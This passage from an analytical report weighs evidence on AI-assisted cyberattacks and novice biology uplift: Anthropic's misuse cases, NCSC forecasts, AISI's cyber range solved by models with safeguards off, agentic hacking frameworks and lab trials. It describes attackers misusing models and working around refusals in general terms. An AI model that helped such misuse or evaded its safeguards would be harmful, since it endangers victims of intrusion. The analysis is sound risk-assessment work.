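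The 33 and 56 per cent are shares of the accounts that got through these filters, so they can change when the filters do. Suppose 1,000 riskier attackers and 4,000 low-risk ones use the service in each half of the year, and Anthropic gets better at finding the riskier ones.

| Invented example | Riskier accounts found | Low-risk accounts found | Riskier share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 4,000 | 33% |
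| Second half | 250 of 1,000 | 200 of 4,000 | 56% |

Nothing has changed among the attackers, and the riskier ones make up 20 per cent of the total in both halves. The whole rise comes from better detection.

Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. One reason to think it did is that Anthropic strengthened its detection of cyber misuse in response to GTG-1002, which it discovered around the start of the second half. The scores also draw partly on Anthropic's automated classifiers, so a better classifier could give a higher score to an account whose behaviour was no worse.

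Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what attackers asked for. For example, use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent, while use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. This makes a real shift more plausible but doesn't prove one, because the figures come from the same selected accounts. If Anthropic kept the necessary records, it could run its newer detection systems over activity from the first six months. If they found many more medium-risk accounts in that period, much of the apparent rise would disappear.

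Anthropic's short version of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), says that attackers are using AI in ways that "make them more dangerous". It later describes the rise as "evidence consistent with" AI increasing the threat attackers pose, which is about as strong a claim as the data support.

### A score that adds

The risk score combines three things: the threat posed by the attacker, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the impact, which may be observed or only potential. Security analysts traditionally multiply:

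risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Guru and colleagues add their components instead of multiplying them, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. They want to identify cases that deserve defenders' attention, including those where one component is missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an attacker uses Claude to develop working malicious software, but there is no sign yet that anyone has released it. A multiplied score would be zero for lack of impact, just when a warning would be most useful. In another, an inexperienced user produces something dangerous by accident, so the missing component is intent.

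Suppose each component runs from 0 to 100, and an attacker scores 90 for threat, 90 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. An equally weighted average gives 60, although there is no victim. Such a score is reasonable for deciding which account to investigate first, but scores can rise without a rise in harm. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

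The 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network after a break-in had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues treat this activity as the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But the score includes impact, so it will tend to be higher for someone who is already inside a victim's network, and part of the relationship may come from how the score is defined. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score barely changed the ranking.

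GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group was dangerous because it could have the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence, which a count of techniques doesn't measure. This conclusion is plausible but depends heavily on one case.

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by Verizon, the American telecoms company, compared an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, with Verizon's own records of more than 22,000 data breaches. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the network-entry techniques that attackers had sought AI's help with, yet its share of actual breaches had barely moved in several years. Verizon took this as a sign that AI might not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The inference is reasonable but not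 conclusive, since phishing breaches can increase while their share stays steady if other kinds of breach increase as well. Verizon's breach records also ended in October 2025, four months before the account data did, and they leave out fraud against individuals.

Verizon also reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 accounts, or at most seven, were high or critical risk. If Guru and colleagues used the same categories, almost all of the rise they found was from low risk to medium. The typical technique attackers sought help with already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and under 2.5 per cent of observations involved rare techniques. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up methods that defenders knew how to detect, but warned that this might already be out of date.

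Verizon found that 31 per cent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) soon misreported this figure as the share of recent breaches that involved AI-assisted attacks.

### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence operations, scams and biological misuse. Anthropic states that these are the most notable and novel cases it found and "aren't typical misuse." They show what some attackers have managed to do with Claude, but not how common such attacks are or how often they succeed.

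The report defines uplift as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". These are different quantities, because a model can make an attacker much faster without increasing the damage if the attacker would have stolen the same files a week later without the model. Graham's testimony had defined uplift in a way closer to the first, as the benefit people get from a model compared with attempting the same thing without one.

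Measuring either quantity requires a comparison, but Anthropic sees attackers only when they work with Claude, never the same attackers working without it. Its investigators use an operation's speed, scale and depth to judge what it would have taken without Claude, and they often conclude that it would have needed a team of skilled people. They may well be right, since they know how such operations usually run, but their conclusion is an expert estimate, whereas an uplift study measures the difference. Anthropic also makes the broader claim that AI has increased the scale and severity of cybercrime as a whole. A set of unusual cases can't establish that, and Bengio and colleagues had left the question open even with a much wider range of evidence.

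Anthropic is more careful about autonomy, which it describes as separate from harm. In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step. These cases help correct the attention that the 80 to 90 per cent figure received.

One case has some outside support. Anthropic linked a group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian espionage, and noted that Microsoft had published a report on part of the same activity in July 2026. Anthropic found that the group had taken email records from at least eight organisations in one part of the campaign. It also identified more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the campaign as having "hit" more than 20.

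The case of GTG-50029, Anthropic's name for a single French-speaking activist, is the clearest argument for separating harm from AI's part in it. In spring 2026 the activist targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software providers. Anthropic found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets it tracked. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. The activist also took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then combined stolen data with material from earlier breaches and put it online in a service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

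By Anthropic's account, this is realized harm, because the organisations lost control of confidential data and the people in the records lost their privacy. Anthropic's records are unlikely to show whether anyone used the service to threaten or harass those people.

It is less clear how much of the harm was due to AI, and the share probably differs between parts of the operation. Other people had stolen the data from earlier breaches, so AI did not cause those thefts. AI probably mattered more to the search service, a substantial piece of software that one person built, which made scattered records much easier to use against individuals. The break-ins are the hardest part to judge. Activists were stealing political data long before chatbots existed, but one person working alone might not have reached 14 organisations without AI. The attacker also used other AI models to check findings, and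 might have done much of the same damage with those models if Claude had not been available. The harm attributable to AI could therefore be much larger than the harm attributable to Claude.

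## British forecasts of AI cyberattacks and the record of 2026

Anthropic can watch attackers only while they use Claude. A government agency sees more, because it has victims' reports and secret intelligence, but it usually publishes only its conclusions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The two years covered by the first forecast have passed, so readers can compare it with what happened.

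### What "almost certainly" means

NCSC Assessment, a team inside the agency, writes the forecasts. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with academic work, open sources and industry knowledge. They describe the likelihood of each judgement with a term from the probability yardstick, a standard British government scale that assigns each term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
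|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

Some of these differ from everyday usage. A "realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, though it may sound more remote. The percentage also applies only to the exact statement the analysts made, so even a very confident forecast can be uninformative if the statement is broad. A forecaster can be 99 per cent sure, for example, that it will rain somewhere in Britain next month.

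### The forecast of January 2024

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected attackers to improve their existing methods rather than invent new ones. It thought unskilled criminals and activists would gain most in phishing and password theft, and that AI would do little or nothing to help anyone with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others after a break-in). It assumed no major breakthrough in AI and expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the effect.

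The NCSC's main judgement did not specify the size of the increase, so even a very small one would have made it true. Some effect was very likely, because the NCSC had also judged that attackers of every kind were already using AI. A forecast of 20 per cent more attacks would have been far more informative, but the analysts could hardly have called it almost certain.

The agency's annual reviews contain three counts that might serve as a test. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported the latest figures.

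| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC supported | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The forecast period ran from January 2024 to January 2026, so it includes all of the 2025 row and parts of the rows on either side. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2025, which is consistent with the forecast, but the number of reports fell. In 2026 significant incidents fell below their 2024 level. A single flaw in popular software can produce a cluster of serious incidents, and officials decide which ones count as nationally significant, so this count can jump for reasons unrelated to AI. None of the columns separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

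Surveys can count victims who never report an attack. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 50 per cent of businesses in 2024 said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 43 per cent in 2025. Most of the fall came from small firms noticing less phishing. Ransomware rose from under 0.5 per cent of businesses to about 1 per cent. The analysts had expected AI to help attackers most with phishing and to make phishing harder to detect, and the survey counts only attacks that firms noticed. The fall in phishing could therefore mean that criminals sent fewer messages, which would seem to count against the forecast, or that they sent more and fooled more people.

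Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments also fell 35 per cent, from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. It attributed the drop mainly to police action against large gangs and victims' growing refusal to pay. AI could have produced more attacks while those two changes reduced what criminals earned from them.

It is hard to think of a result that would have proved the main judgement wrong, because it was about AI's effect and nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI. The analysts worsened this problem in the last paragraph of their assessment by writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". Under that rule, any rise confirms the forecast, whatever caused it, while better defences or better-hidden attacks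 could explain a fall.

Some of the smaller judgements were easier to prove wrong. The one about lateral movement may have failed, since Anthropic later found 54 banned accounts that had used Claude for lateral movement. Those accounts show that attackers wanted the help, but not how much they gained from it.

Politicians and officials soon stopped mentioning the probability. A foreword to the agency's annual review for 2024 stated as a present fact that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", but did not measure the increase (NCSC 2024). In May 2025 the minister Pat McFadden presented the agency's next forecast as an intelligence assessment that "shows AI is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks, as Tech Monitor reported. The assessment showed that analysts expected this increase with about 95 per cent confidence.

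### Forecasts to 2027 and 2028

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the assessment McFadden was describing, repeats the broad claim but adds some that are easier to check. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the analysts were almost certain that AI would shorten it further. They judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and thought skilled people would still have to take part.

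If such an attack occurs, it won't prove the analysts wrong, because "unlikely" allows a probability of up to 35 per cent. Assessing forecasters who give odds requires scoring many forecasts. The 2024 assessment used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nine times. If those had been nine independent predictions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, there would have been a 63 per cent chance that all nine were right. Analysts who were right only 85 per cent of the time would still have had a 23 per cent chance of getting all nine right. The nine overlap considerably, so they would be even less useful as a test.

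The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the projections to 2028. In the annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the agency said it was highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It considered it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. The Straits Times headline *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) presents the first forecast as almost certain, but the agency's "highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the attack will not happen.

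This forecast is an improvement because it specifies a date and an event, but the event is attempted misuse, whether or not harm follows. A ransomware attack that engineers stopped within an hour would fulfil it. An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, described in the annual review, shows the difference between an attempt and harm. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for the attack, and Constantin reports the NCSC's estimate that 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked. The forecast also depends on what counts as AI-powered, a question that did much to discredit the claim about 80 per cent of ransomware.

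Earlier in 2026 Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said in another forecast for 2028 that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The headline figure in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* comes from the same occasion. That figure is hard to reconcile with 80 nationally significant incidents in a year unless the two counts use different thresholds, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other.

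The agency's statements have differed on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In September 2026 its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, argued that AI would help attackers more, at least for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The annual review, six weeks later, predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", provided that they invested in it. The two views are compatible if the first is about the next year or two and the second about the longer run, but together they are consistent with almost any outcome.

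### A network with no planted way in

The strongest evidence of capability came on 1 December 2026, when the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and this one imitates the IT systems of an invented firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. In earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

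| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest of the twelve runs took the five hours given in the headline, and the typical run took almost three times as long. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before.

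Twelve successes in twelve runs is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with any true success rate above about 78 per cent on this network. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists further limits. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI said the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or cause harm on a live network.

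The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, but warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. That seems right, and some evidence from outside the simulation supports it. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

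AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal seeking the same access would have to get around them or wait for a downloadable model of similar ability. The NCSC expected such models during 2027, since open models were four to six months behind the best. The gap had been six to ten months in tests in 2025, though AISI cautioned earlier in 2026 that the shorter gap did not show whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

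GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the second half of November. It therefore can't explain a rise in attacks that began in September.

### Twice as many known flaws

On 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published that year in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that a rival counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Many companies and researchers contributed, and Anthropic's search programme accounted for only 442 of the flaws, about 0.5 per cent.

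VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. This sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

2025: 1.4% × 48,150 ≈ 670

2026, to 13 November: 1.4% × 100,222 ≈ 1,400

The total number of flaws doubled while the share exploited held steady, so twice as many were exploited, and in 2026 it took only ten and a half months to reach that number. The share would have had to fall to about 0.7 per cent for the number of exploited flaws to stay at 670.

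The calculation is reliable only if the share of flaws that are exploited is accurate. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and their exploitation, shows both counts but deliberately does not divide one by the other. One reason is that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the count of flaws without any change in the software or the attackers. Lists of exploited flaws are also dated by when someone added an entry, so an entry from 2026 may concern a much older flaw. Zero Day Clock had recorded 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of the year, which suggests that about two fifths of the November total had appeared since the end of August. Attackers had had little time to exploit these newer flaws, and researchers had had even less time to detect any exploitation.

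The number of flaws recorded as exploited depends on who is monitoring them, as a case from the same month shows. OpenEMR is free software for medical records, used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers serving over 200 million patients. VulnCheck published a large batch of OpenEMR flaws in November 2026 and set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in 23 days. All eight were on VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, but none was on the US government's list. The 200 million patients are a measure of exposure, while the 1,000 attacks are attempts and came from only 12 internet addresses. The attackers broke into decoys, so these break-ins exposed no patient's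 records.

More exploited flaws may not mean more victims. If attackers used twice as many flaws but hit half as many organisations with each, the number of victims would stay the same. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered with AI had been exploited as of July 2026, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping research more than attack. But publishing a flaw puts organisations that take months to install updates at greater risk until they do, because attackers can learn from it where to look.

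### "A marked rise"

When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

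The two statements can both be true, because the first was about all exploitation and the second only about attacks that used AI. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month throughout the autumn, and the number that use AI rises from 50 to 200. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but only because existing attackers changed their tools. Total attacks may also have risen, with victims' reports taking some weeks to reach the agency. The figures in the annual review can't show which happened, because they stop at the end of August.

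The announcement of 24 November was a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run a series of hacking tools by itself. Security teams developed them to test their own defences. Attackers were combining them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency named six of these programs and said Artex was getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some attacks in the British wave caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

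Downtime is realized harm, while a foothold is a successful break-in that may lead to harm later or not at all. Neither Martin nor Faisal says how many attacks there were, how many occurred in the months before September, or how the agency decided that an attack had used AI. "A marked rise" could therefore mean an increase from five cases to fifteen or from 500 to 5,000.

The method matters because these programs are noisy, and an investigator who has learned to recognise Artex will find it in cases that in the spring would have looked like ordinary automated scanning. Better detection may explain part of the rise, as it may with Anthropic's banned accounts. The agency may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as protecting victims or hiding its detection methods from attackers, but a monthly count with a stated definition would reveal little about the victims or the methods.

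The agency also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools the AI agents ran gave attackers "no new capability". But it credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they work faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. The agency used "capability" in two senses, since attackers may have no new techniques but be able to use the old ones far more often.

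In an invented example, a person working by hand probes 20 organisations a week and gets into 5 per cent of them, or one. An agent running the same tools is clumsier and gets into only 2 per cent, but it probes 400, so it breaks into eight. If its noise lets defenders shut out half of the intruders before they do any damage, four remain. Much more harm is therefore compatible with both "no new capability" and the claim that nearly all of the harm was preventable, since many organisations had not taken the precautions. It is harder to say how much of this harm is attributable to AI, because the weaknesses were open to anyone and other attackers might have found some of them a few months later.

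On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The warning is evidence of attempted misuse, but it does not show how many attempts did damage. It also makes it less likely that the British rise was only a quirk of British reporting. However, the British and American governments share intelligence, and the FBI had already issued an alert about Artex, so its warning is weaker support than an independent count would be.

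## Laboratory trials of novices using AI for biology

The reports on cyberattacks have no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. Researchers who study biological weapons can't observe attackers either, but their uplift studies compare volunteers working with and without AI. The measured effect of AI shrinks as the tasks get closer to physical work. Models outscore expert virologists on written questions, and AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based problems. In the largest laboratory trial, slightly fewer people finished the main tasks with AI than without it.

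### What a virology score leaves out

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment has failed. Test-takers must select all the correct statements from a list, so even specialists average only about 22 per cent. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. A year later SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52 per cent, more than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54 per cent for a later model.

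These scores are good evidence that the models can give expert advice. But the person who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out most of what doesn't matter. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to do all of that alone, then judge whether the reply makes sense and carry it out by hand. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, raises the related problem that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. The test also has no human user, so it can't show how much further someone would get with the model than with a search engine.

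### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Early trials found little difference between people with and without AI. In 2024, RAND published a study in which people planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports no statistically significant difference in the viability of RAND's plans and at most a mild, non-significant gain in OpenAI's study. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested much weaker models than today's.

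*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that biology novices performed much better with AI models from 2025 than without them. The study had two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and internet-only access from one task to the next. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with AI or with internet-only access. People without AI could search the web but had to avoid chatbots and AI search summaries.

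Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds without AI = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with AI = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, an accuracy of about 18%

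So accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a big effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value for no effect. But the novices with AI were still wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, and only ten people supplied all the written answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' score from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI would beat a virologist with AI. On one virology design task, people scored no better with AI (53.4 per cent) than without it (58.2 per cent). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right source. That is plausible,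 though the task also had an incomplete prompt and models refused to answer some requests.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using AI. In molecular biology, for instance, the model scored 49.2 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The novices were discarding good answers or not asking for them.

According to the study's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. In the body of the paper, this figure is the share of participants who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, which would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards.

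### Four of 77 and five of 76

Laboratory studies before 2026 were pilots with ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large trial, run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

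The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Neither group received protocols or technical instruction, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a further task in measuring genetic material.

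Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before the participants began. In a trial with five tasks and many smaller steps, differences could easily appear by chance, and researchers who choose their measure afterwards can pick the one with the most striking result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial because they had supplied only small amounts of one material, but they did so before they knew who had used AI.

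| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **4** | **5** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

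Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. The P value is not the probability that AI had no effect.

There were only nine completions, so a few people could have changed the result. If two more participants with AI had finished and two fewer without it, the count would have been six to three, and AI would have appeared to double the success rate. The interval in the last row of the table is wide for this reason. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it would have been, and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

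Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At those rates, a trial of this size would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as its statistical power. But only 6.6 per cent of participants without AI finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12 per cent with AI. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 450 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

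### "No help" and "danger"

The interval leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices in a laboratory, and there are also some signs that it did. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. More of them succeeded, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 79.7 per cent succeeding with AI and 62.5 per cent without it (P = 0.025). That is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple tests, and four independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive.

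Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though the raw ratio was 0.79, because the model draws on other tasks where people with AI did better. The range of 0.69 to 2.4 in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also comes from this model. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

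People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but the steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence of a dangerous trend than 21 separate results would be. The same people appear in every step, and nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones, so a modest advantage at the start shows up again in later steps. The one exception was the last step of assembling DNA, where 12 people with AI succeeded and 14 without. That step matters because a person who doesn't finish the assembly has nothing to use in the next task.

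A 1.42-fold gain would also be small in absolute terms. It would raise a completion rate of 6.6 per cent to 9.4 per cent, or about two more people in a group of 77. The participants all worked with harmless materials in a laboratory that someone else had set up.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

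| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true completion rate between about 2 and 13 per cent, so even the superforecasters' estimate of 16 per cent was too high. The trial is much weaker evidence against a modest benefit from AI. The median forecaster expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio is within the trial's interval, so the forecasters may have been less wrong about how much AI helps.

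After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and an outbreak counts if it kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small revision seems about right because the trial tested only one group of people on part of one route to a weapon.

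### Old models, new users and real attackers

The most serious objection to relying on the trial now is that its models date from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so more accurate models might help novices more. This is some evidence against the view, which some people took from the trial, that biology depends on skills nobody can learn from text and that newer models therefore wouldn't change much.

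In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which could be worked out on a screen, and then join them in the lab. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

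If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The true figure could be lower, since people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but the finding only concerns the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet tested the newer models with novices in a comparable trial.

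A related complaint is that the participants were not very good at using AI. They had four hours of general training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. Hong and colleagues reply that neither heavier users nor people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at growing cells. This reply is weak because struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

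Zhang and colleagues' results support the complaint, since their novices also failed to get all the help the models could provide. An attacker with months to prepare could practise using the models, or use tools that others had built to make them easier to work with.

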